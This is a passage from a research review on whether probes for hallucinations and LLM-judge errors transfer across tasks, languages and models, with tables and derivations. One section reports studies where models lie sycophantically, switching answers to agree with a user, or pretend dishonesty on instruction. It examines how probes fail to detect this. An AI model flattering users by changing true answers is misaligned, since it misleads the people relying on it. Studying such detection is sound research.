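Features that compare hidden states lose little performance when a probe transfers between the two Arabic datasets, and they remain the best single group. This fits Srey and colleagues' result for Internal Variance. When the probe transfers between languages, however, they become the worst group. Attention and probability features alone average 0.637 across languages, which is better than all three groups together. These cross-language results contradict Alansari and colleagues' general conclusion that hidden-state features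 are the most transferable.

One model, Silma, accounts for most of the difference between hidden states and attention. Without it, the average scores for transfer between languages are 0.592 for hidden-state features and 0.599 for attention. Silma is optimised for Arabic, and a detector trained on its English hidden-state features scored 0.324 on Arabic, so it ranked false answers below true ones. A feature set with dozens of numbers can therefore reverse its ranking, just as a single number can.

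The HalluScore results are also less certain than they look from the averages, because some models gave very few correct answers. Judging by its scores, Phi-4-mini got only about nine of its 206 test answers right, and a different nine could have produced a very different AUROC.

### Judging programs

Code allows a stricter test because running a program against its test suite shows whether it works, without an annotator. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, found that a probe on the hidden state of a single token could predict whether a generated program was correct, with an AUROC of up to 0.90 on LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic problems. Models that used the hidden states of many tokens in sequence were not consistently better. Transfer was possible, but performance dropped, and the size of the drop depended on the setting.

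Klassert predicted only whether the program was correct. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026), a later study from the same group, separated this from whether a model's verdict on the program was correct, which is what VERDI predicts. In that study, two models wrote programs and then answered Yes or No to whether each program was correct.

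The researchers compared three main sources of confidence. The simplest is the probability of the model's Yes or No, which needs no training. The second is a linear probe on the whole hidden state. The third uses only six directions in the hidden state, chosen because they control the verdict. To find these directions, the researchers copied part of the hidden state from one judgement into another and adjusted the directions until the second judgement's answer changed to match the first. For verdicts, a probe on the hidden state's values along these six directions predicts Yes or No, and the distance of its output from 0.5 is the confidence.

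The table shows the results for Qwen3-Coder-30B. LCB is LiveCodeBench and BCB is BigCodeBench, which contains practical tasks that use software libraries. The last two columns are averages over Python, C++ and Java.

| AUROC | LCB self-fit | BCB to LCB | BCB self-fit | LCB to BCB | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Is the verdict right?** | | | | | | |
| Answer probability | 0.672 | 0.669 | 0.555 | 0.552 | 0.644 | 0.643 |
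| Whole hidden state | 0.699 | 0.516 | 0.639 | 0.480 | 0.761 | 0.668 |
| Six directions | 0.740 | 0.695 | 0.579 | 0.485 | 0.758 | 0.728 |
| **Is the program right?** | | | | | | |
| Answer probability | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| Whole hidden state | 0.844 | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.656 | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| Six directions | 0.838 | 0.815 | 0.664 | 0.642 | 0.861 | 0.810 |

Changing the programming language was a fairly mild shift, and the six directions transferred best across languages when predicting whether the verdict was right. Changing the benchmark hurt transfer more. Verdict probes trained on LiveCodeBench scored slightly below chance on BigCodeBench, although the same hidden states predicted program correctness there with an AUROC of about 0.65. Good transfer for either verdict or program correctness is therefore weak evidence of good transfer for the other. Much research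 on internal features concerns whether an answer or claim is right, so it may overstate how well a probe on a judge's verdicts would transfer.

When Campos and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on six random directions, it scored between 0.48 and 0.61 on a new programming language, against 0.70 to 0.75 for the six chosen directions, so the small number of directions does not by itself explain the result. The six-direction probe's advantage over the ordinary probe was specific to one model. With gpt-oss-20b, it scored 0.646 on a new language and the ordinary probe scored 0.668. At some layers of that model, directions that gave almost perfect control over the verdict were no better than random directions at predicting whether it was correct.

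These probes respond in large part to how difficult the problem is. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe applied to the hidden state before the model had written any code predicted program correctness with an AUROC of 0.891, and one applied after the model had processed the finished program scored 0.886. When the researchers compared correct and incorrect programs only within the same problem, the scores fell to 0.514 and 0.553. Such probes can help choose which problems need testing, but they are little help in choosing between two solutions to the same problem.

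Campos and colleagues also tested EigenScore, which compares the hidden states of several programs written for the same problem and treats greater similarity as higher confidence. It isn't trained on labels, so it has no learned weights that could fail on a new task. But when used to predict which LiveCodeBench problems Qwen3-Coder would mostly solve, it had an AUROC of 0.504, compared with 0.877 for the average answer probability.

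### Access and cost

The choice of features often depends on what the model's provider makes available. With a commercial judge, the options are VERDI's trace features and sometimes token probabilities. The other features require a self-hosted model, although Srey and colleagues also got usable scores by passing finished text through a second, open model.

| Features | Access needed | Main advantage | Main cost |
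|---|---|---|---|
| Trace features | text | work with any judge | a written trace for every verdict |
| Answer probability | probability of the verdict token | no labels or training | often a weak signal |
| Raw hidden states | the model's weights | high scores on the source task | labels from the source task, and large losses on new tasks |
| Attention | the model's weights | Lookback Ratio transfers well within a task | memory on long texts |
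| Internal Variance | the model's weights and all output probabilities | small loss between tasks on one model | lower scores on the source task |
| Directions that control the verdict | the model's weights, and the ability to change hidden states | small loss between programming languages on one model | several GPU hours of training per layer |
| Agreement between samples | hidden states of several answers | no labels or training | several answers to each question |

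Klassert left out attention because of the memory it requires. The number of attention weights grows with the square of the text's length, while the number of hidden-state values grows linearly. For a text of 2,000 tokens, a model with 1,024 heads has about 4.1 billion attention weights, which take up 8 gigabytes at two bytes each. The hidden states of all its layers, with 4,096 values per token in each layer, take up about half a gigabyte. A program can avoid storing the attention weights by computing the Lookback Ratio as the model writes, but it still needs access to them.

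The need for labelled data is less of an obstacle. In Srey and colleagues' tests on a single dataset, the first 128 to 256 labelled examples provided most of the useful performance, and adding more brought only modest gains for the strongest features.

Internal features and trace features may also need different prompts. When Srey and colleagues asked for one sentence of reasoning before each multiple-choice answer, probes on internal features generally did worse than when the model answered directly. Longer reasoning recovered part of the loss. The effect varied with the feature and the model, and on a set of hard mathematics problems, reasoning improved both Gemma's answers and the probes. To combine the two kinds of features, one could ask the judge for only a verdict first, then for a full trace in a separate call, but this requires running the judge twice and the two verdicts will sometimes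 differ.

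## Why a probe works on one new task and fails on another

The weights w of a linear probe define a direction in the model's hidden-state space, which has thousands of dimensions. The probe scores an output by how far its hidden state lies along w. Only this direction affects the ranking, so a transferred probe's AUROC depends on whether correct outputs in the new task tend to lie further along w than incorrect ones.

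Most of the probes below predict whether a statement is true, so their scores may not carry over to probes on a judge's verdicts.

### Negated statements

Negation is the clearest case of a direction that points the wrong way. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, using simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They then tested the probes on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

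From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. A probe with 4,096 inputs can thus reverse its ranking, as a single-number feature can. Probes from the middle layers ranked both kinds of statement correctly.

The explanation comes from *Truth is Universal*, which approximates a statement's hidden state as a sum of three parts:

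h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average hidden state for the statement's topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones.

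The average difference between true and false is therefore 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. Suppose a probe trained on affirmative statements uses t_G + t_P as its direction. On negated statements, the average score of the true ones minus that of the false ones is

2(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 2(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

The probe works if t_G is longer than t_P and performs at chance if they are equally long. If t_P is longer, the difference is negative and the ranking reverses.

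The relative sizes of the two directions change across layers as this predicts. At layer 7, Poulis and colleagues found that t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in hidden states and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, which *Truth is Universal* had examined, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P. Probing a later layer can therefore fix the problem without new training data.

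Adding negated statements to the training data also works, because the probe can then separate t_G from t_P. In *Truth is Universal*, a classifier built on t_G was trained only on simple true and false statements. It reached about 94% accuracy on 104 replies that Llama 3 8B wrote in role-plays, such as one in which an estate agent hides a termite problem. An ordinary logistic regression trained on the same statements averaged 79%.

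### Harder questions

The right direction can also change when a task needs more steps. Poulis and colleagues tested this with statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities was almost perfect on new lists of two, but its AUROC on lists of five was 0.57. A probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the hidden states contained information about the answer, but along a different direction.

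Missing knowledge can't explain the loss, because every task used the same facts about where cities are. The self-fit score dropped as soon as the lists had three cities. With two cities, the model can check whether both are in the country without counting. But longer lists also made the statements longer, and the researchers could not rule out an effect of length.

Arithmetic showed a similar pattern. Probes trained on equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, did much worse on equations with two, and worse still on equations with three. Probes trained on two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on three. This is partly because the model's hidden states separated correct from incorrect three-operation equations poorly, so even a probe using the right direction would have achieved little.

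The best layer to probe also differs between tasks. Probes could read the truth of simple facts in early to middle layers, while the correctness of arithmetic and counting emerged later. A layer chosen for its score on an easy source task may therefore be too early for a harder target task.

### Asking the model for a judgement

An earlier idea for improving transfer is to turn every output into a true-or-false question. A model's hidden states mainly serve to predict the next word, and the word after a plain statement may have little to do with whether the statement is true. If the prompt ends by asking whether the statement is correct, its truth matters for predicting the next word.

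Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*, compared truth directions across Azaria and Mitchell's six topics using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They calculated each topic's direction by subtracting the average hidden state of its false statements from that of its true ones. Adding the question "Is the above statement correct?" after each statement raised the average cosine similarity between topics from 0.46 to 0.79 with Llama 2 7B Chat.

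The wording of the question matters. Zhang and colleagues tried ten versions and measured how much of the variation in hidden states lay along the truth direction. The share was about 7% without a question and between 9% and 15% with one. Researchers can use this measure to choose the wording with labels from the source task alone.

The method could in principle apply to any task, because a question and its answer can be combined into a single statement, as in Mahaut and colleagues' "The answer to [question] is [answer]", and the model can then be asked whether that statement is correct. But as Ha and Vo point out, Zhang and colleagues tested only material that already consisted of true and false statements. Zhang and colleagues' results therefore cover new topics and sentence forms but do not extend to new tasks.

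In a partial test across tasks, Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. Without this instruction, probes trained on one-step arithmetic already transferred well to simple facts, with an average AUROC of 0.96. The instruction raised this to 1.0. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred weakly without the instruction and reached 0.96 with it. Transfer to the counting tasks stayed poor. In two Gemma models, the gain appeared mainly in transfer from counting to simple facts, so the benefit depends on the model.

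The instruction also changes the direction. For simple facts, the directions learned with and without an instruction were almost at right angles, while those learned with differently worded instructions were similar. A probe fitted on plain statements may therefore fail on the same statements inside a judge's prompt.

The benefit seems to depend on both the question and the cue to answer it. Extra words alone do not produce it. When the researchers replaced the question with a nonsense phrase or with "Read the following sentence", the direction still changed, though less, and transfer looked much as it did without an instruction. When they kept the question but removed "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the original. A judge's prompt normally includes both the question and the cue, so a judge may already get much of this benefit if the source and target prompts are similar.

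### Separate directions or a shared one

Researchers disagree about whether different tasks share a direction. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue that tasks mostly don't. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were right, using seven datasets that covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. With Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The exceptions included the probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which had a cosine similarity above 0.7 and transferred well to each other's datasets.

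Probes trained on a mixture of six datasets did substantially worse on a seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. Azizian and colleagues then took six separate probes, one from each dataset, and used labels from the seventh to find the best combination of their directions. This combination also did worse than the probe trained on the seventh, so part of the seventh task's direction was missing from the other six. A more complex classifier, with 16 small neural networks and a mechanism for choosing between them, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six datasets.

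They also observed that hidden states from different tasks form separate clusters. This is weaker evidence, because the direction from wrong to right can be the same within each cluster even when the clusters are far apart. In the formula from *Truth is Universal*, such a gap changes only μ. It can make a fixed threshold fail, but it doesn't affect AUROC within a task.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, report even lower cosines. They gave three models factual and false responses from TruthfulQA and two dialogue datasets, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. For each dataset, they calculated the difference between the average hidden states for factual and false responses. The cosine between these differences averaged about 0.12 across datasets. When they split TruthfulQA into two halves with different categories of question, the cosine between the halves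 was 0.85, so noisy estimates do not explain the low figure.

A cosine of 0.12 is still about nine times the 0.013 expected for random directions in a space this large. Good probes use a different direction from the average difference. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights gave an average AUROC of 0.952 within a dataset, compared with 0.834 for the average difference. The cosines between the regression probes could therefore be higher or lower than 0.12.

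The source of the text also made a large difference. In a small test with Qwen 2.5 7B on TruthfulQA, Lee and colleagues applied the direction derived from supplied answers to answers the model had generated. The AUROC was 0.477, slightly below chance. The benchmark was the same, so a difference in topic can't explain the failure.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, found a direction that works to some extent on new tasks. They trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested them on eight datasets from three other kinds: short-answer questions, summarisation and sentence completion. With Llama 2 7B Chat, the probes averaged 69% to 70% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA had 82% accuracy on TruthfulQA but 54% on the eight new datasets.

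The variety of training tasks mattered more than the number of examples. Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added more kinds of task, while ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. The shared direction still missed much of the information useful on the test datasets, since the logistic regression's accuracy rose from 69% to 79% when the training data also included examples from them. Asking the model whether each answer was correct, without any probe, achieved 65%. With the 13-billion-parameter version of the model, the best probe beat this method by only about one point.

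These findings conflict less than the papers' conclusions do. Both groups found that a probe trained only on other tasks does worse than one whose training included the target task. Liu and colleagues emphasise how far their probe scores above chance, while Azizian and colleagues emphasise how far theirs falls below the self-fit score.

The number of training datasets probably explains some of the difference. Ha and Vo trained Llama 2 probes on two datasets and tested them on a third. AUROC was between 0.010 lower and 0.019 higher than with the better of the two datasets alone, so adding a second dataset made almost no difference. Six datasets may also be too few. But the studies also differed in other ways. Liu and colleagues selected the outputs of particular attention heads, which beat whole-layer hidden states by at least three points, and their examples came with the answers supplied.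 Azizian and colleagues used whole-layer states and the model's own answers. Nobody has tested these factors separately.

### General and specific directions together

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model has some directions that indicate truth in every domain, some that work in several, and some that work in only one. A probe trained on one domain learns a mixture of these, because nothing in its training data favours the general directions.

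In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five types of statement transferred well to the others. The types were definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on facts about the world.

The same probes almost completely failed on two kinds of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. The first was sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. The researchers asked science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the reply as a lie. They compared these lies with honest replies to prompts that had the same question and biography, but where the user preferred the model's original answer.

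For the second kind, expectation-inverted lying, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers labelled true statements as lies. With these labels, a probe that responded only to literal truth would score near 0, and one that responded only to the user's expectation would score near 1. The actual score was 0.55, which matches neither prediction. A probe trained on these labels scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary types, a partial reversal.

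Training a model as a chat assistant may contribute to the failure on sycophancy. Probes trained on four of the ordinary types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the 70B model before this training and 0.62 afterwards. In the 8B model, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.59. A new version of a model can therefore need a new probe even if the task is unchanged.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it did well on every one, including both kinds of lying. They conclude that a general direction exists and that training on a single domain fails to find it. To show that domain-specific directions also exist, they repeatedly fitted a probe and removed its direction from the hidden states, first removing directions shared by all domains, then those shared by some. Probes fitted on what remained were still accurate in their own domain but close to chance elsewhere.

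The evidence for specific directions is convincing and agrees with an earlier result in *Truth is Universal*, where true and false statements about cities were still separable after both t_G and t_P were removed. The joint probe is weaker evidence for a general direction, because it was trained on every domain it was tested on. It could be a sum of specific directions that do not interfere with one another. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and Azizian and colleagues found that adding the weights of seven separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven datasets.

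A better test leaves the target task out of the training data. The good transfer between the five types of statement and Liu and colleagues' results on eight unseen datasets both come from tests of this kind. These results are evidence that many tasks share a direction, but not that this direction works for every task.

### Predicting transfer from the directions

If a probe's direction is a mixture, its specific part does harm only when the new task's hidden states vary along it. The ordinary cosine ignores this and gives every dimension equal weight. Ying and colleagues instead use the Mahalanobis cosine:

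cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) · √(vᵀΣv))

Here u is the direction of the transferred probe, v is the direction of a probe fitted on the target task, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states on the target task. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the target data, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between those scores.

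In an invented two-dimensional example, right and wrong outputs are equally common. Their averages on the first coordinate differ by 2, and each group has a standard deviation of 1. The second coordinate is independent noise with the same average for both groups. The best target probe gives the noise no weight, so v = (1, 0). The transferred probe has u = (1, 3) because the second coordinate was useful on its source task. The ordinary cosine between u and v is 1/√10, or about 0.32.

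The total variance of the first coordinate is 2, made up of 1 within each group and 1 from the gap between their averages. Suppose the second coordinate barely varies on the target task, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. Then

cos_Σ = 2 / (√(2 + 9 × 0.01) × √2) = 0.98

If its standard deviation is 3 instead, the 0.01 becomes 9 and the result falls to 0.16. With normally distributed scores, the AUROCs are as follows.

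| Spread of the second coordinate | Ordinary cosine | Mahalanobis cosine | Transferred AUROC | Self-fit AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.92 |

Both rows use the same two directions, yet the probe transfers almost perfectly to one target and hardly at all to the other. So a low ordinary cosine, like those Azizian and colleagues report, doesn't prove that two probes would disagree in practice.

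The Mahalanobis cosine can also explain why transfer is better in one direction than the other, as between MNLI and TriviaQA. It uses the target's covariance, so it can change when the source and target swap, while the ordinary cosine between the two probes stays the same.

On the real data, a straight line based on the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in transferred AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte repeated the comparison with other layers, two smaller models, and tasks unrelated to truth (*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, 2026). R² for the Mahalanobis cosine was above 0.93 in every condition, while R² for the ordinary cosine fell as low as 0.06.

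They also proved why the relationship is almost straight. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for right and wrong outputs, divided by the typical standard deviation within each group. If the scores in each group are normally distributed and the groups are equally large, then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. When the best possible probe separates the target's groups very clearly, the Mahalanobis cosine approaches s/√(4 + s²). Both quantities rise with s and then level off at a similar rate. At s = 1 the AUROC is 0.76 and the cosine 0.45, and at s = 2 they are 0.92 and 0.71. Plotted against each other, the two curves nearly cancel out into a line with a slope of about 0.56.

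Confidence probes usually don't meet the conditions for a common slope. The proof assumes targets with almost perfect self-fit scores, but these probes often have self-fit AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.85. In simulations with weakly separable tasks, each task had its own slope, and R² across all of them fell to 0.67. Unequal numbers of right and wrong outputs also changed the slope. For any one target, the theory still implies that a source with a higher Mahalanobis cosine has a higher AUROC.

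For targets with self-fit AUROCs between about 0.6 and 0.9, the formulas also imply that the Mahalanobis cosine is roughly the share of the self-fit probe's advantage over chance that survives transfer. The mathematics doesn't require hidden states, so this rule can apply to VERDI's seven features. The FEVER-trained probe preserved about three quarters of the advantage on both targets, so if its scores are close to normally distributed, they would correlate at roughly 0.7 to 0.8 with the self-fit probes' scores. The company-trained probe preserved 10% on SummEval, so its correlation would be only about 0.1.

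Computing the Mahalanobis cosine requires target labels to fit v, and someone who has those labels can measure the transferred probe's AUROC directly. For now, the cosine is mainly useful for explaining why a transfer worked or failed.

### What this implies for fact verification

None of these studies trained a probe on FEVER alone, so we can only infer how well such a probe would transfer. Training on a fact-verification dataset should push a probe towards a general direction, because the dataset contains true and false claims on many topics, some of them negated, and the model is prompted to judge them. A set of trivia questions with the model's own answers is less varied.

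FEVER includes the negated claims a probe needs to separate truth from polarity, but most of them are labelled Refuted, so a probe can also use negation as a shortcut for predicting the label. Equal numbers of supported and refuted claims within each polarity would remove this shortcut.

A probe that predicts whether a judge's verdict is correct has a similar problem. A truth direction ranks YES verdicts correctly but NO verdicts in reverse, because a NO verdict is correct when the claim is false. t_P reverses in the same way for negated statements. The probe's training data should therefore include both right and wrong YES verdicts and both right and wrong NO verdicts. Balancing true and false claims does not guarantee this.

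Short claims may also be too easy to prepare a probe for harder tasks. Probes trained on single facts about cities transferred well to statements that joined two such facts, but not to statements that required counting. A FEVER-trained probe might therefore work on a summary with two or three separate claims but fail when the judge has to add up figures or keep track of several results. It would also be unlikely to detect when a judge changes its verdict to agree with a confident user, since probes trained on five other kinds of truth failed to detect this.

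For finding a general direction, training a probe on many tasks, including fact verification, is probably better than training it on fact verification alone. Liu and colleagues needed only about ten examples from each dataset, so adding a few examples from dozens of other tasks may improve transfer more than adding thousands of FEVER claims.

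## Testing a claim that a probe transfers

A transferred probe can score above 0.5 for reasons that have little to do with its source task. For example, the target task may be easy to predict by any method, or the wording of its outputs may reveal the labels. A few checks can expose most of these problems. The easiest is to compare the probe with a score that needs no training.

### Compare with untrained scores

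Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes on ten datasets to predict whether a model's answer was correct, then tested each probe on the other nine. The datasets covered trivia, questions about a passage, common-sense reasoning, natural language inference, mathematics and film review sentiment. In all four models, most transferred scores were above 0.5, which would suggest that the tasks share a signal of correctness.

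Orgad and colleagues then subtracted the score of an untrained baseline. The baseline is the lowest logit (the number a model computes for each possible token before converting to probabilities) among the tokens of the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Transferred probes rarely beat it. Most of the exceptions were transfers between tasks that need similar skills. These included transfers among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and a set of questions about film roles, which all test factual recall, and among Winobias, Winogrande and MNLI, which Orgad and colleagues class as common-sense reasoning.

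The evidence is stronger for the factual group. With Mistral 7B Instruct, the baseline scored 0.74 to 0.77 on the three factual datasets, so a probe had to be fairly good to beat it. On the common-sense datasets, the baseline scored 0.48 to 0.54, so a probe barely above chance could beat it and count as an exception. Other untrained scores would have set a higher standard. For instance, the lowest logit in the whole response scored 0.61 on Winogrande. Reporting several baselines is therefore better than relying on one.

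The difference in AUROC between a probe and a baseline shows which ranks answers better, but not whether they contain the same information. Two scores with an AUROC of 0.70 may make different mistakes, and averaging their rankings could then beat either one. If the average is no better than the baseline alone, the probe has added nothing useful.

Orgad and colleagues also used labelled examples from the target dataset to choose which layer and token to probe. Someone without target labels couldn't do this and might get lower scores. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models they tested are now old, so the exact scores matter less than the method.

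### Count reversed rankings as failures

Orgad and colleagues reported the transferred scores as max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC) instead of ordinary AUROC, which turns 0.30 into 0.70. They wanted to know whether a direction learned on one dataset carries information about correctness on another, even if its sign is reversed. That is a reasonable research question, but a user without target labels cannot tell that the ranking is reversed and would accept the wrong outputs.

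This measure also can't fall below 0.5, so errors in opposite directions no longer cancel out. Two transfers that score 0.30 and 0.70 average 0.50, but their adjusted average is 0.70.

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) trained a linear probe called DRIFT to detect hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported answers, from the differences between a model's hidden states at several upper layers. The table shows how probes trained on five source datasets performed on a sixth, HaluBench, with Llama 3.3 70B. The adjusted scores and averages are calculated from the published AUROCs.

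| Source | Self-fit on the source | AUROC on HaluBench | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.640 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.595 | 0.586 | 0.586 |
| Legal | 0.478 | 0.346 | 0.654 |
| MedHallu | 0.401 | 0.327 | 0.673 |
| RAGTruth | 0.437 | 0.307 | 0.693 |
| Average | | 0.458 | 0.666 |

The last three probes scored below chance on their own source datasets, so they had learned nothing useful there. After the adjustment, all three appear to transfer better than the TruthfulQA probe. This may be because right and wrong outputs in HaluBench differ in some simple way, such as length or topic, so that many directions separate them, some with the wrong sign.

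Untrained scores can be reversed too. When Orgad and colleagues tested the base version of Mistral 7B on MNLI, the average probability of the answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.02. Adjusting for the reversal would raise this to 0.98, above the 0.84 of a probe trained on MNLI and applied to the last answer token. A comparison that adjusts the probe's AUROC should therefore adjust the baseline's as well.

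### Look for clues in the text

A probe may also detect how a benchmark was put together. Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared 22 detection methods on six datasets. They report that in four of these, the prompt contained both a correct answer and a hallucinated one. To measure how much the wording alone could reveal, they scored how similar the hallucinated answer was to the reference answer based on the words the two shared, giving more weight to rarer words. This score uses no hidden states, yet its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal dataset, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

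DRIFT scored 0.96 on the original HaluEval, but its score fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. This drop is better evidence of a problem than the similarity scores, because the similarity calculation uses the answer key and could not work as a detector in practice.

The exact figures need caution because *PARALLAX* reports conflicting values. It gives the similarity score on HaluBench as both 0.77 and about 0.50, and DRIFT's score on MedHallu as both 0.55 and 0.89. But the fall on HaluEval agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that a direction derived from supplied answers failed on answers the model generated.

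A fairer control is a simple classifier that uses only the words of each output. Researchers can train it on the same source examples and labels as the probe, then test it on the same targets. If it transfers as well as the probe, the comparison provides no evidence that the hidden states helped. A second classifier that uses only the output's length can show whether length alone is enough.

VERDI's features already come from text, so it needs a different control, a classifier that receives the claim and the evidence but not the judge's trace. If this classifier predicts the judge's mistakes as well as VERDI does, VERDI may only be identifying difficult items rather than faults in the judge's reasoning. The control is especially important for FEVER, where the wording of a claim is often enough to predict its label.

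### Check the labels

Free-form answers need some method of marking, and a poor method can distort both training and testing. A common choice is ROUGE-L, which measures how far the words of an answer match those of a reference answer in the same order. Suppose the reference is "Hartford" and the model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford". The answer contains the whole reference, but only one of its six words matches, so

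ROUGE-L = 2 × (1 × 1/6) / (1 + 1/6) = 0.29

With a threshold of 0.5, this correct answer counts as wrong. Longer answers tend to score even lower, so a probe trained on these labels can learn to predict length instead of correctness. Srey and colleagues cite earlier work showing that AUROCs become misleading when labels and confidence scores both depend on length.

They compared three automatic methods with a human annotator on 100 answers from each of three datasets. AlignScore is a trained model that scores whether two texts are consistent, and the LLM judge was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The table gives Cohen's kappa, followed by the percentage of matching labels. Kappa is 0 when agreement equals the level expected by chance and 1 when agreement is perfect.

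| Labelling method | TriviaQA | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.684 (85%) | 0.228 (55%) | 0.756 (95%) |
| AlignScore | 0.728 (87%) | 0.220 (60%) | 0.756 (95%) |
| LLM judge | 0.960 (98%) | 0.820 (94%) | 0.879 (97%) |

On SciQ, ROUGE-L disagreed with the annotator on 45 of the 100 answers. The kappas and percentages together imply that the annotator accepted nearly 80 answers and ROUGE-L fewer than 40. Almost all the disagreements must therefore have been correct answers that ROUGE-L marked wrong.

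Srey and colleagues then trained probes on each set of labels while keeping the test labels fixed. Probes trained on the LLM judge's labels consistently had the highest AUROC. This comparison somewhat favours those probes, because an LLM judge also produced the test labels. But the test labels agreed so well with the human annotator's that at least part of the advantage is probably real.

A labelling method that works on one dataset can fail on another. When the same Gemini model checked 104 claims about books, it marked every one as true, which gave a kappa of 0. If 90% of the claims were true, it would still have agreed with a perfect annotator 90% of the time. Researchers should therefore check a sample from every dataset and report kappa as well as percentage agreement.

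A program can label fact-verification verdicts accurately by comparing each one with the answer key. If a researcher labels trivia answers with ROUGE-L and compares trivia with FEVER as training data for a probe, the FEVER probe could transfer better simply because its labels are more accurate.

### Test on mistakes that models make

Artificial errors can be much easier to detect than real ones. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment with true and false statements and reproduced the original accuracy of about 83% with Llama 2 7B. Many of the false statements were made by swapping in a random wrong value, which can produce sentences as odd as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion".

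They then built a harder set of statements. For each fact, they filled the same sentence template with other values and kept only false versions to which the model gave about the same probability as the true one, or a higher one. They also dropped facts whose true version had a low probability, because the model probably hadn't learned them. A probe trained on the original statements had 74% accuracy on the new ones. Training on the new statements raised this to 77%, so the original probe transferred fairly well to more plausible falsehoods.

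Probing did much worse on the model's own answers. Servedio and colleagues asked the model each TriviaQA question ten times, had GPT-4o mini mark the answers, and kept the questions that the model got right about half the time. They trained probes on answers to questions from all but one of the quiz websites in TriviaQA and tested them on the remaining site. Average accuracy was between 56% and 59%, depending on the layer, where guessing gives about 50%. Choosing a different threshold did not help. The probes were trained on generated answers, so a change from artificial to real errors can't explain the low scores.

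This test is unusually strict, which partly explains the result. Every question has about as many right answers as wrong ones, so detecting difficult questions doesn't improve a probe's score. The probe has to separate right and wrong answers to the same question, which Campos and colleagues' code probes also did poorly.

The choice of token may also matter. Servedio and colleagues followed Azaria and Mitchell in using the last token of each statement. On TriviaQA with Mistral 7B Instruct, Orgad and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.71 from the last token of the response and 0.85 from the last token of the exact answer. They also used the answer-token probe to choose among 30 responses to the same question. On questions where the model gave right and wrong answers about equally often, a random choice was right 45% of the time and the probe's choice 78%. With the base version of Mistral, the figures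 were 36% and 54%. So some models encode information that distinguishes right from wrong answers to the same question, but not every probe can use it.

A probe on a judge model is trained on real errors, because the judge made them. The text being judged may still be artificial, as in FEVER, whereas a deployed judge will often check text written by another model. A probe trained on FEVER should therefore also be tested on the judge's verdicts about model-written claims, summaries or reports.

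### An experiment on fact verification

None of these checks can show that fact verification is a better source than other tasks. That requires several fact verification sources and several sources from other tasks, all as similar as possible apart from the task. The following design would suit probes that predict whether a judge's YES or NO verdict is right.

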